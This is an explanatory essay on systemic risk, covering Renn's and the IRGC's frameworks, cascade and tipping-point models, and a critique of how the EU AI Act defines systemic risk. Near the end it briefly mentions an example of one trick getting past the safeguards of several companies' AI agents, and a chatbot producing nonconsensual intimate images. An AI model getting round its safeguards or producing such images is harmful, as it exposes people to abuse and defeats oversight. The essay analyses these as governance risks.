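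Renn adds that the fire stays small because modern cities no longer burn down. In a town of closely packed wooden houses with no fire brigade, the same fire could destroy the whole town. Building rules and fire brigades stopped this risk from spreading. The kind of risk therefore seems to depend more on the surroundings than on the hazard, and people can sometimes change which kind it is.

### Complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity

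The IRGC published its framework in 2005 as a white paper, *Risk Governance – Towards an Integrative Approach*. Risk governance covers all the actors, rules and processes involved in gathering and judging information about risks and making decisions. The framework runs from framing a problem through assessment and evaluation to management, with communication at every stage. It applies to all kinds of risk and distinguishes three things that can make a risk hard to handle.

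*Complexity* means that many causes interact, so nobody can predict how the whole will behave from how each part behaves. Renn suggests a possible connection between the financial crisis of 2008 and the later Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Investors short of attractive alternatives speculated in food, which raised the price of rice and corn. Poor countries went further into debt to feed their people and stopped investing in health care, which left them badly prepared for the virus. Renn says only that one cannot rule this out. It would be hard to claim more, because even if each of the five links in this chain had an independent 80% chance of being real, the chance that all five were real would be only about one in three.

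*Uncertainty* means gaps in knowledge. In 2013 German federal agencies gave parliament a scenario for a pandemic caused by a SARS-like virus, which they expected once in 100 to 1,000 years. The chance of such a pandemic within a decade is therefore between about 1% and nearly 10%, a difference that matters to a health minister deciding how many masks to store. Covid-19 arrived six years later, but one event is weak evidence of how often such pandemics occur.

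*Ambiguity* is legitimate disagreement about what the facts mean or what to do about them. When Covid vaccines were scarce, most countries began with the oldest people. They could instead have begun with people of any age who had weak immune systems, such as cancer patients. Two doctors who agreed on all the data could still reasonably disagree about who should be vaccinated first.

Renn pairs each difficulty with a strategy. Complexity calls for a strategy based on probabilities, in which experts try to model the causes. For uncertainty he recommends resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover, because nobody can calculate exactly how much protection is enough. Ambiguity calls for discussion with the people affected.

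Sorting risks in this way is useful when one difficulty dominates, but systemic risks tend to have all of them. In *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives* (2022), Renn and several co-authors treat high complexity, multiple uncertainties, major ambiguities and effects beyond the system where the trouble began as characteristic of systemic risks. People managing such a risk need experts, spare capacity and public discussion at the same time.

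### Renn's list of properties

In a 2016 article, Renn describes systemic risks as global, with tangled causes and nonlinear effects, and as *stochastic*, meaning that chance partly determines the outcome. He also stresses what he calls ripple effects, the harm a failure does outside the field where it began. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, for example, fairly healthy financial firms also suffered, and taxpayers paid the bill.

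In a 2017 paper, Renn and three colleagues kept the four properties but added detail. Renn (2021), in *New challenges for risk analysis. Systemic risks*, made two larger changes, which the table shows.

| Property | 2016 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Global | Global | Across boundaries |
| Causes | Interconnected and complex | Interconnected and complex | Highly complex |
| Cause and effect | Nonlinear | Nonlinear, often with unknown tipping points | Nonlinear, with tipping points |
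| Chance | Stochastic | Stochastic, so more than one future is possible | Stochastic |
| Public attention | Discussed, but not on the list | Discussed, but not on the list | Often less than the risk deserves |

Replacing "global" with "across boundaries" extends systemic risk to many more cases. If a power failure in one country stops its hospitals and water pumps, it crosses the boundaries between sectors even if it affects no one abroad. This brings Renn closer to the OECD, which was concerned with such failures from the start.

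Including public attention is stranger, because it describes the people who face the risk. Covid-19 was no less systemic in March 2020, when almost everyone was thinking about it. Renn avoids the worst of this problem by writing "often", and it seems best to read the property as a common symptom. *Systemic Risks* (2021), a web dossier by the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS) in Potsdam, hedges in the same way. It groups low awareness with a lack of suitable policy instruments, and lists long periods of stability followed by sudden collapse as a separate characteristic.

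### Why people pay too little attention

IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) explain the lack of attention to systemic risks, drawing mostly on Renn. One reason is that people expect a cause to be close to its effect in time and space. They readily connect a burnt school with a faulty heater, but are much less likely to connect a poor harvest with something that happened ten years ago on another continent.

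Tipping points also interfere with learning by trial and error. A fishing fleet that catches slightly more every year earns more every year, until the stock collapses. The fleet learns that it was overfishing only after the collapse, when it may be too late to use the lesson. Renn (2022), in *The Systemic Risk Perspective*, recommends simulations and graphic displays, which would let people see a collapse without living through one. This is sensible advice, though it depends on a model that places the tipping point roughly where it is.

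IRGC adds that people benefit when others pay to reduce a shared risk. Suppose ten firms fish the same stock. A firm that cuts its catch loses €10,000 this year and leaves fish that will later be worth €3,000 to each of the ten firms. If it acts alone, it ends up €7,000 worse off while its rivals gain. If all ten cut their catch, each ends up €20,000 better off, but no firm has a reason to go first.

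The last reason IRGC gives is that each participant is responsible for one part of the system, while nobody has a recognised right to intervene in the whole. IRGC quotes the British Academy's reply to Queen Elizabeth II, who had asked why nobody foresaw the financial crisis. The academy said that everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, and often well, and that the failure was in not seeing how the separate imbalances added up.

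These reasons explain different things. The firms in the fishing example may understand the danger, but more publicity would not change what each would lose by holding back. They need an enforceable agreement. The British Academy blamed a failure to see the whole system, which better monitoring might correct, whereas a lack of legitimacy would remain even if everyone could see it.

### The argument against earlier definitions

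*Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) argues that confusion about the term "systemic risk" has held back both research and policy. It begins with the OECD's definition of a systemic risk as one that affects the systems on which society depends. Applying this definition, Renn and colleagues say, requires knowing how large the impact must be, how large a group of people counts as a society, and how much that society must depend on the system. The OECD answered none of these questions, and they see no plausible way to answer them.

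Renn and colleagues' other main target is a 2003 definition by George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott, who were writing about banks. Kaufman and Scott defined systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, with most or all of its parts failing together, rather than just individual parts. Renn and colleagues object that this definition is far too broad. A firm is a system, and most of its parts stop working at once when it goes bankrupt. The same is true of an animal that dies or a match that is lit. Yet economists had introduced the term to distinguish the failure of one bank from a failure of the financial system.

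The objection is correct about the wording but slightly unfair to Kaufman and Scott, because readers of an article about bank regulation would have known which system they meant. The wording becomes a problem when someone applies the definition to other fields, as Renn himself had done in 2016, when he called it "robust enough" for much broader systems, including the global climate. IRGC was still quoting it in 2018.

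Renn and colleagues also criticise a narrower definition that three international financial bodies, including the International Monetary Fund, gave the G20 governments in 2009. It covers disruptions to financial services that arise from damage to the financial system and could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy". The EU used nearly the same phrase a year later when it set up the European Systemic Risk Board. Renn and colleagues ask what counts as serious, how anyone would know beforehand that an event had this potential, and where the financial system ends. They add that the choice of definition has political effects. If a troubled bank poses a systemic risk, a government has grounds for rescuing it, and people who disapprove of rescues have reason to distrust the term.

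### Moments when several futures are possible

Renn and colleagues start from examples of systemic risk that nearly everyone accepts, rather than offering another one-sentence definition. Their examples are the financial crisis, climate change and the international tensions that could lead to a third world war. They then look for what these have in common, and count other risks as systemic if they resemble these examples. The approach comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the things we call by one name may share overlapping likenesses, as members of a family do, without all having any one feature in common.

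They draw the four properties in the 2017 column of the table from their examples, and add an explanation of where such behaviour comes from. Klaus Lucas works on thermodynamics, and much of the explanation comes from physics. If someone gently heats a thin layer of liquid from below, heat rises through it while the liquid stays still. Above a certain temperature difference between the bottom and the top, the liquid begins to turn in regular cells, and tiny random movements can determine which way a cell turns. Physicists call the point at which a system can go more than one way a *bifurcation point*. The slow outside influence that brings the system there, in this case the heating, is a *control parameter*.

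Renn and colleagues describe the 2008 financial crisis in these terms. The financial system had long been stable, but globalisation tied banks more closely together and weakened national regulators' control, while private debt grew. These changes brought the system to a bifurcation point, where a rapid series of dealings among a few people ended in the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers. If those dealings had gone slightly differently, the system might have continued as before or changed in some other way. Renn and colleagues also think that rising inequality contributed to the crisis by increasing demand for credit. They reject the popular claim that public debt contributed, because they find neither a mechanism nor evidence for it.

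The explanation depends on individuals and the whole system influencing each other. An example is Nicole Saam's 1999 computer simulation of military coups in Thailand. Each simulated person favours either democracy or military rule, and their probability of changing sides depends partly on what others think. The balance of opinion affects the chance of a coup, and the regime in power affects opinion. The simulation produced long calm periods broken by coups, much like those in the Thai record. It could not predict the date of any particular coup, and Renn and colleagues say that no one should try to do so with a model of this kind.

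Not every bifurcation point is dangerous. Renn and colleagues think the world will have to pass through some to end poverty without ruining the environment. They speak of a systemic risk when people believe that a global bifurcation point could lead to a future they consider catastrophic. By "catastrophic" they mean a future that a person would not accept in exchange for any amount of something else. Some people would give up coral reefs for enough economic growth, and others would refuse however much growth they got in return. Renn and colleagues regard neither group as irrational.

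This definition seems no easier to apply than the OECD's, because it raises the same questions about the size of the society, the degree of dependence and the size of the impact in other words. An official could try it on the ordinary AI model that runs appointments in most of a country's hospitals. Those hospitals are not a global system, so the case seems to fail at once. If the official relaxes that condition, as Renn did later, they must still judge whether the hospitals are near a bifurcation point, which people can seldom tell in advance. They must then decide whether the result would be catastrophic, and a colleague with different values may disagree.

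Defining systemic risk by whether people expect a possible catastrophe also excludes dangers that nobody has noticed. But Renn thinks that systemic risks typically go unnoticed, and the UN makes the same point with its image of mountains hidden below the clouds. It would be more consistent to say that a systemic risk exists when a catastrophe is possible, whether or not anyone expects it.

Renn and colleagues would probably accept part of this criticism. They say there is no need for a single standard definition, and suggest that people who prefer simpler concepts should perhaps leave systemic risks alone. Arguing from agreed examples is a respectable method, similar to how courts use precedents. It suits researchers choosing what to study, but is much less helpful to a company that has to know today whether a legal duty applies to it.

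The 2017 paper is more useful as a guide to what analysts should watch. It directs them to slow changes they can measure during calm years, such as the growth of private debt, and to connections. Renn and colleagues cite research on stress tests, in which regulators examine how banks would cope with a crisis. This research shows that a bank's position in the financial network matters at least as much as its size.

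### The IRGC's guidelines of 2018

IRGC's guidelines are for managers and policymakers and do not cover purely financial risks. More than 40 experts contributed to them. IRGC compares three types of risk.

| | Conventional | Emerging | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Known and well defined | New, or known but appearing in new conditions | A single failure threatens a system through contagion |
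| Main difficulty | Few surprises, since proven rules exist | Unfamiliar, with uncertain causes and probabilities | Tangled causes, nonlinear effects and poorly understood connections |
| Examples | Bicycle theft, car accidents, salmonella, obesity | Products of synthetic biology, malaria at higher latitudes | Pandemics, the 2008 crisis, the Aral Sea |
| Response | Standard regulation | Early detection, readiness to revise decisions | Adapt or transform the organisation and the system |

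IRGC accepts that the types overlap, and that a systemic risk may first appear as an emerging one. Some of the examples are still doubtful. Obesity is familiar, but few countries have found rules that reliably reduce it. Salmonella is a conventional risk in most years, but British scares over it were part of the background to the BSE affair. IRGC's longer list of systemic risks also includes the threat that ride-hailing services pose to taxi firms. These services may well transform a taxi firm's entire business, but passengers can still get a car, so it is hard to see which system of society would break down.

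The taxi example makes more sense given IRGC's purpose, which is to help an organisation cope with changes in the systems around it. The guidelines set out seven steps:

1. Explore the system, including its boundaries and its connections with other systems. IRGC warns that any boundary is an artificial aid to analysis.
2. Develop scenarios, including unlikely ones. The aim is to find out how trouble could spread, and IRGC does not ask for probabilities.
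3. Set goals, and decide how much risk and uncertainty to tolerate.
4. Develop strategies together with others in the system. These may include backup systems, or barriers that split a network into separate parts before a failure can cross it.
5. Deal with unexpected obstacles and sudden shifts. In an emergency an organisation can begin here.
6. Choose a strategy, test it on a small scale if possible, and put it into effect with clearly assigned roles.
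7. Monitor the results and revise the strategy, ideally on dates fixed in advance.

Organisations can reorder and repeat the steps as they learn. This flexibility is reasonable because an intervention can change the system it was meant to protect. The IRGC gives the example of higher dykes, which make people feel safe enough to build on the land behind them, so a breach does more damage than before.

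IRGC estimates that limiting catches can sometimes save a fishery in less than a decade, while restoring a damaged shoreline takes about four decades to do the same. If a government waits for clear signs of collapse, it may still have time to limit catches, but it will be far too late to save the fishery by restoring the shoreline.

IRGC wants a process manager, or "navigator", to guide an organisation through the steps. This person brings together experts from different departments, talks to outside organisations, explains scientific findings and keeps track of who is responsible for what. The name comes from ships, where the navigator plots the course and the captain gives the orders. IRGC admits that a navigator cannot make leaders spend money now on problems that may arise after they leave.

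A navigator also cannot give orders to anyone outside the organisation. This is a serious limit, because IRGC itself holds that nobody has the legitimacy to act on a whole system. Most of the guidelines help each organisation to understand its own part better and to cooperate with its neighbours, but the ten fishing firms could all have excellent navigators and still overfish the sea. IRGC mentions one case in which governments created the missing authority. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and individual countries could then regulate their own industries. That took an international treaty, which the seven steps cannot provide.

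### The properties applied to the Aral Sea

The Aral Sea in Central Asia was once one of the four largest lakes in the world. From the 1960s, Soviet irrigation projects diverted its two main rivers to cotton and wheat fields. IRGC reports that the lake had shrunk to 10% of its original size by 2007 and its eastern basin had dried up by 2014. Storms now carry salt and pesticide residues from the exposed lake bed across the region, contaminating water and damaging people's health.

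Renn's property of crossing boundaries fits this case very well, since a decision about farming ended up harming fisheries and public health. Nonlinearity fits only partly, because the tipping point was in the lake's ecology more than in its size. The lake has no outlet and loses water almost entirely by evaporation, so it shrinks until evaporation from its smaller surface matches the remaining inflow from the rivers. If the inflow halves, the surface shrinks proportionately, to roughly half. The salt, however, stays behind. A lake that has lost nine tenths of its water can be up to ten times as salty, and at some point as the salt concentration rises, its fish can no longer breed.

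IRGC calls the change in the Aral Sea irreversible and says that the lake could not recover even after the cause was gone. This is too simple, because the cause is still present. Farmers still take large amounts of water from the rivers that feed the lake. The small northern part has also partly refilled since Kazakhstan completed a dam there in 2005.

Two other properties fit the Aral Sea poorly. The consequences were complex, but the main cause was clear, and chance played little part because the lake dried up after people diverted its rivers. On a strict reading of Renn's list, the Aral Sea might not qualify as a systemic risk. IRGC avoids this problem by saying that systemic risks are "often" stochastic and "potentially" global. This wording keeps the example but leaves open how many of the properties a risk must have.

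The case also fits poorly with the claim about divided responsibility. Until 1991 one state, the Soviet Union, controlled nearly all of the land that drains into the lake. It had the authority to act on the whole system and used it to grow cotton. IRGC attributes the overuse to political and economic ambitions. Its account of shared responsibility better fits the period since 1991, when several independent countries have had to agree on how much water each may take.

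## How a local failure spreads: cascades, tipping points and shared dependence

The OECD, the UN and Renn support their accounts of systemic risk mostly with cases, such as the Taiwan earthquake, the Bangkok floods and the 2008 financial crisis. These cases show that damage can travel along connections, but nobody can repeat the earthquake with different power lines to find out how much the connections mattered. Simple mathematical models let researchers change the connections and keep everything else the same.

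In these models, a *network* is a set of parts with links between some of them. The parts can stand for firms, power stations, banks or people. A part's *neighbours* are the parts it is linked to. In a *random network*, every pair of parts has the same small chance of being linked.

### When extra links stop a cascade

A power grid can absorb small faults for years and then collapse after one that looked no different. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, tried to explain such collapses with a single rule. A part fails permanently once the failed share of its neighbours reaches a fixed threshold. Watts, a sociologist, was thinking mainly of people who copy one another's choices, but he counted power grid failures as the same kind of process.

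Suppose the threshold is 0.18. If one supplier fails, a firm with five suppliers loses 20% of them and stops work, while a firm with six loses just under 17% and keeps working. One failed neighbour is therefore enough to make a part fail if it has five or fewer links, but not if it has more.

In a large random network, let *z* be the average number of links per part. Suppose a failure reaches a part along one of its links. The part topples if it has at most four other links, and the failure can then spread along those links. *R* is the average number of new links opened to the failure for each link it has used. It equals the chance that the part topples multiplied by the average number of other links among parts that topple. The cascade can keep growing if *R* is above 1, but soon dies out if *R* is below 1.

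For this threshold, Watts's condition for large cascades simplifies to R = z × P(X ≤ 3) > 1. Here P(X ≤ 3) is the probability that X, a random whole number, is at most 3. X follows a Poisson distribution with mean z, the usual distribution for the number of links per part in a large random network. The probability is about 0.265 when z is 5 and 0.151 when z is 6.

| Average links per part (z) | Chance that one failed neighbour topples the part reached | Average other links of parts that topple | R |
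|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 81.5% | 2.38 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 44.0% | 3.01 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 28.5% | 3.18 | 0.91 |

Large cascades are possible only when the average number of links per part is between just over 1 and about 5.8. With one link per part, a failure has too few routes to spread far, even though almost every part is fragile. With six, it has many routes, but most of the parts it reaches can withstand the loss of one neighbour.

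Watts's model helps with a difficulty in the OECD's study, which treated extra interactions as a danger in one place and a source of stability in another. In the model they can be either, depending on how many there already are. But the benefit of extra links depends on the assumption that a part keeps working as long as a certain share of its neighbours do. This is reasonable for a baker with six flour suppliers, but not for a car maker that buys six different components and needs all of them, because each new supplier is one more that can stop production.

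The most worrying networks in the model are those with almost enough links to be safe. Most shocks hit parts that can withstand the loss of a neighbour, so the failure stops at once. Very rarely, a shock starts a cascade among the remaining fragile parts. Once enough of these have failed, parts with six or more links have several failed neighbours and fail too, until nearly the whole network is down. Watts simulated a network of 1,000 parts with an average of 6.14 links, and a shock brought down the whole network in just one of 1,000 trials. That average is above the limit of 5.8, but the limit is exact only for an infinitely large network. Anyone who had watched only the other 999 trials would have called the system very stable, and nothing about the shock that caused the collapse would have warned them.

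Watts also found that networks were more prone to large cascades when their parts had different thresholds. They were less prone to large cascades when a few parts had very many links and the first failure was random, although a failure that began at one of those well-connected parts was more dangerous than average.

### Two networks that need each other

A power cut can stop phone masts, and engineers may need phones to restore the power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this mutual dependence with two random networks of equal size, which could represent power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. To keep working, a part must also stay connected to the *core*, the one large group of connected parts that remains in its own network.

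Suppose an accident destroys some of the power stations at random. Their computers fail immediately, which cuts some of the surviving computers off from the core of their network. Those computers then fail, and their stations fail too. This cuts off more stations, and the damage spreads back and forth between the two networks until it stops or no core is left.

Let *a* be the average number of links a part has within its own network, *p* the share of parts that survive the accident itself, and *M* the share of all the original parts that still belong to the core at the end. For a single random network, M satisfies

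M = p(1 − e^(−aM))

where e is the constant 2.718. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of a part's links leads to the core. For two coupled networks with the same average number of links, the equations in the paper reduce to

M = p(1 − e^(−aM))²

The bracket is now squared because a part has to pass the same test in both networks. Solving the two equations for an average of four links gives these results.

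| Share of parts the accident removes | Core of a single network | Core of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 74% | 2% | 0% |

The single network loses its core when the average number of links to surviving parts falls to 1, which with four links means removing 75% of the parts. The coupled networks need an average of 2.4554, so they collapse when the accident removes 38.6%. This comparison slightly overstates the single network's resilience, because its core is already tiny well before 75%. More importantly, the single network gets steadily worse, which gives an operator some warning, while the coupled pair still has 31% of its parts in the core just before the limit and then loses all of them.

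Buldyrev and colleagues also found that two networks that depend on each other are more vulnerable to random failures when they have a few very well-connected parts than when all their parts have similar numbers of connections. A well-connected part may depend on a poorly connected partner and fail with it. In a single network, a few very well-connected parts usually have the opposite effect.

Two later findings are more encouraging. In the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, including Buldyrev, report that close to the limit the core shrinks very slowly at first, which might give operators time to stop the cascade with modest means. They also report that the collapse becomes gradual rather than sudden when enough parts can work without a partner, as a control computer with a battery can. Making the best-connected parts independent helps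 more than choosing parts at random.

### Ten services and one supplier

Failures can also coincide without one causing another. Suppose ten services each fail on 1% of days. On average, 0.1 services fail per day, whether they fail independently or all fail together because they rely on one supplier that is down on 1% of days.

The chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^-20, if they are independent. With the shared supplier, it rises to 1%, or three or four days a year.

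A customer of one service could not tell whether the ten services share a supplier or fail independently, because that service fails equally often either way. Someone who watched all ten might prefer the shared supplier, since 99% of days would pass with no failure anywhere, against about 90% if the services were independent. But when the shared supplier fails, all ten services fail together and nobody can switch to another. As with the OECD's supertanker, the average loss stays the same while the worst loss grows. The shared dependence is harder to see than a supertanker, because ten services with different names and owners look like ten separate risks.

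Even a little *shared dependence* matters. If only one in every hundred of each service's failures came from the supplier, all ten would still fail together on about one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. A figure like 10^-20 isn't credible for real services, because they always have something in common, such as the weather or a public holiday.

Barriers between the services, which could help contain a cascade, would do nothing here because the failure does not travel between services. A second supplier would help. If five services used each supplier and the suppliers failed independently, all ten services would fail together on one day in 10,000, though the number of days with some failure would roughly double. The same arithmetic would apply to ten services built on one AI model, provided a fault in the model stopped all of them.

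### Tipping points and the way back

Watts built his model so that a failed part never recovers. Some systems, though, are hard to restore because they have two stable states, each of which sustains itself.

Shallow lakes are the standard example of a tipping point. In *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, Scheffer (2001) describes how plants keep a clear lake clear by holding down the mud and taking up nutrients. In a turbid lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and fish stir up the bare mud, and the fish also eat most of the tiny animals that would otherwise keep the algae down.

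Klose, Karle and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*, use about the simplest equation that behaves like this:

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

Here *x* is the state of the system, with values below zero for clear water and above zero for turbid water. *dx/dt* is the rate at which x changes, and *c* is the outside pressure, such as the amount of fertiliser that washes into the lake. The numbers have no units, and a negative c means low pressure. The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero, which for c = 0 happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The two outer states are stable because the system returns to them after a small disturbance, whereas a small disturbance at 0 sends it towards one of the outer states.

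The table follows a clear lake as the pressure slowly rises and then falls again.

| Pressure (c) | State (x) | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | Clear |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | Clear |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | Clear |
| 0.39 | +1.16 | Turbid |
| 0 | +1.00 | Turbid |
| −0.38 | +0.63 | Turbid |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | Clear |

The clear state disappears when the pressure reaches about 0.385, the tipping point. Returning the pressure to 0, where the lake was once clear, does not bring the clear water back. The pressure has to fall below −0.385. The gap between these two thresholds is called *hysteresis*. Because of it, a government that cuts pollution to the level of twenty years ago may not restore clear water, even if it has correctly identified the cause of the damage. *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* describes the same gap in PCLake, a much more detailed lake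 model.

The equation also helps explain Renn's point that chance matters near a tipping point. At a pressure of 0, a shock has to move x by 1 to push a clear lake past the dividing line into the turbid state. At a pressure of 0.38, a shock of 0.11 is enough. A storm that would have left the lake clear ten years earlier can then make it turbid, even though the pressure has not reached the tipping point.

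Tipping can also spread. Suppose a second lake lies downstream and has a pressure of 0.30, below its tipping point. The first lake adds 0.1 times its own state, x, to this pressure. While the first lake is clear, its x is −0.63 and the effective pressure on the second is about 0.24. If the pressure on the first lake rises from 0.38 to 0.39, its x jumps to 1.16 and the effective pressure on the second rises to about 0.42. The second lake then tips too, although nobody has added more fertiliser directly to it. Klose and colleagues suggest that a chain of real lakes could turn turbid in this way, and they apply the same reasoning to the Greenland ice sheet and Atlantic Ocean currents. They present these cascades as possibilities and do not estimate how likely they are.

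The idea of a single tipping point is still a simplification. It assumes that one variable matters and one cause drives it, according to *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025). Klose and colleagues note that some systems tip because the pressure changes too fast, even if they could have coped with the same change made slowly. For such a system, a regulator would need to know a safe speed of change as well as a safe level of pressure.

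Even the evidence from lakes is disputed. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* that the idea of two stable states did not help explain long-term records of chlorophyll, which indicates how much algae a shallow lake contains. Hysteresis is still possible, but this finding is a good reason for caution about claims of it in financial systems or societies, where the data are usually worse.

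### Do the same patterns appear everywhere?

In a 2018 essay, Klaus Lucas, Renn and the economist Carlo Jaeger went further than any of these models requires, arguing that systemic risks in nature, technology and society develop in the same basic ways and that physics and chemistry can explain why.

Lucas, Renn and Jaeger give the laser as one example. An ordinary lamp emits many different light waves. In a laser, once the energy supply passes a threshold, one wave outgrows the others and then influences the atoms that produce it. The strength of that wave now describes most of what the system does, and the details of each atom hardly matter. Physicists call such a quantity an *order parameter*. Lucas, Renn and Jaeger think public opinion can work the same way in a society, because citizens create it and it then influences what they think. If the details of the parts hardly matter, a laser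 and a society could follow similar equations even though their parts are very different.

They call this likeness a *homomorphism*, which in mathematics means a mapping that preserves structure, but they do not define such a mapping between a laser and a society. Their evidence is a series of examples as different as ant colonies and stock markets, and the fact that quite different equations can produce the same patterns.

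Klose and colleagues point out that a class of more complicated systems behaves like their simple equation around its tipping points. This mathematical result justifies using one equation for lakes and ice sheets. But it applies only to systems with the type of tipping point the equation describes, and researchers need data to establish whether a particular system has one. A sudden collapse after a long calm is weak evidence of this, because a cascade in Watts's model, a shared supplier or a very large shock could also cause it.

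Lucas, Renn and Jaeger limit the comparison between physical and social systems. Physicists know the laws that govern atoms and light, whereas modellers of societies have to assume how people will behave. The three therefore expect social models to produce scenarios rather than predictions, and describe the common patterns as a "heuristic tool" for knowing what to look for. They also say it is still unclear how much of a systemic risk's development is peculiar to each case. This modest claim is reasonable, but an analyst cannot use the comparison with a laser to work out how much private debt is too much.

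### Real networks are not random

The network models assume that parts are linked at random, but the connections in real power grids and banking systems depend on geography, cost and history. Watts acknowledged this and said he used random networks because their mathematics is manageable.

The rules for failure may also be unrealistic. Valdez and colleagues warn that the model of coupled networks does not apply directly to power grids, although the original work used them as an illustration. In the model, any part cut off from the core fails, but a region cut off from the rest of a real grid can often still power itself, and engineers sometimes split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade.

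Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested how coupling affects cascading failures, using data on the Polish power grid, with 2,383 connection points, and an invented communication network of a similar shape. They knocked out 5% of the points at random and varied how many points in the grid had a link to the communication network. In a simple model like Buldyrev's, every increase in coupling made the system weaker. They also tried three models that calculated how electricity would flow. In two of these, more coupling made the grid stronger, because the control centre could see which lines were overloaded and reduce supply or demand in time. In the third, coupling did harm because a power station shut down as soon as it lost communication. Korkali and colleagues regard that design as unrealistic.

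These results also come from simulations, and they assume a control centre that chooses its actions well. But they refute any general rule that connecting two systems makes both more fragile. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) reports that isolated networks had the fewest small cascades, but some interconnection was better at preventing the largest ones.

People can also change a system while it is failing, as wholesalers did by hoarding chips after the Taiwan earthquake and foreign technicians did by helping France after its storms. Watts's model does not account for this, because each part's threshold stays the same whatever happens around it. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* identifies human agency as the missing link between the natural and the social sciences in this field.

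Watts, and Buldyrev and colleagues, proved that under their assumptions the same parts can form a system that survives a shock or one that collapses, depending on how they connect. One such example is enough to show that testing every part separately cannot always establish that the whole is safe, even if the example does not resemble Poland. The models do not prove that any real system is close to collapse, and figures such as 39% apply only to the models.

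The shared-supplier calculation assumes much less than Watts's model. It requires only a supplier whose failure stops everyone who relies on it, with no random network or threshold. An authority with a reliable list of who depends on whom could look for such suppliers. To predict the kind of cascade Watts describes, it would also need to know how much loss each firm can withstand, which many firms probably do not know themselves.

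## The view that the Act dropped the interactions that make a risk systemic

In the network models, a system's connections helped determine whether it survived a shock. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk instead starts with the capabilities of the most advanced AI models. Hacker and colleagues call this a conceptual error. They argue that research on finance and other complex systems has for decades looked for systemic risk in the interactions between parts, whereas the Act defines it by a property of one part, the AI model.

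### Seven definitions and four dimensions

Hacker and colleagues collect seven definitions from finance, climate research, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and draw four dimensions from them:

- *Scale*: the harm affects a large part of a system.
- *Collective harm*: the damage can exceed the sum of individual losses, as when an institution stops working.
- *Irreversibility*: the harm lasts a long time, and nobody may be able to undo it.
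- *Complexity*: the parts interact, so a failure can cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

The seven definitions support these dimensions unevenly. Five describe harm that spreads, including one by the physicist Dirk Helbing, who contrasts independent failures with cascading ones in a network. The other two, one of them Kaufman and Scott's, mention the breakdown or disruption of a system but not how it comes about. None mentions irreversibility. Tipping points are a good reason to add it, but irreversibility cannot be required of every systemic risk, because engineers can often repair a blackout within days. Hacker and colleagues write only that the harm is "potentially irreversible".

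Their case against the Act depends mostly on the point that harm spreads. If harm becomes systemic by travelling along connections, nobody can tell from a model's abilities alone whether it poses a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues warn that by classifying models by computing power, the law may overlook a small AI system deep inside critical infrastructure, like the hospital model, and catch one that was trained with a lot of computing power but has little connection to the rest of society.

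### Four levels of failure

Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk. The wording of Article 3(65) reaches them to different degrees.

| Level | Example | Does the Act's definition reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| One widely used model | Bias in a leading language model enters hiring, lending and content moderation together | Yes, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models |
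| Several models | Financial institutions use models trained on similar data and react alike in a crisis | No, since it does not mention failures that models share |
| Model and platform | Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produces intimate images of people without their consent | Partly, with much of the work left to the Digital Services Act |
| Model and institution | Police send officers where software tells them to, and the software has learned from biased records | Rarely, though separate rules for high-risk uses cover much police software |

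The definition still covers some connections, because its last clause requires that a risk can spread along the value chain. Hacker and colleagues contrast this "vertical" spread with the "horizontal" spread among users that the Digital Services Act addresses. A fault in one model that reaches a thousand products fits the clause well, but two models failing together do not, because neither is downstream of the other.

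Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives an example of such a joint failure. Someone finds a trick that gets past the safeguards of one company's AI agent, and the trick also works on similar agents at other companies before any of them can respond. Each company could review its own model carefully and still not know how many others share the weakness. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also looks for systemic risk in events that arise when several agents interact.

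Under one of the AI Act's recitals, a very large platform with a built-in AI model normally meets its duties under the Act by managing risks under the Digital Services Act, unless there is a significant systemic risk that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this arrangement can work only if someone assesses the model and the platform together. A recommendation algorithm can show a model's harmful output to millions of people, so separate assessments may miss most of the danger.

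### What the word "specific" excludes

Hacker and colleagues consider three things that "specific to the high-impact capabilities" could mean:

- A whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be peculiar to the most advanced models. This would exclude many risks, because older models pose them too.
- The level of a risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.
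- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if ordinary models share them. Writing text would be enough.

They would like a more open rule, but conclude that comparing levels is the correct reading. The Act's general definition of risk suits such a comparison, and the Commission assumes in its guidelines that high-impact capabilities go beyond what ordinary models can do.

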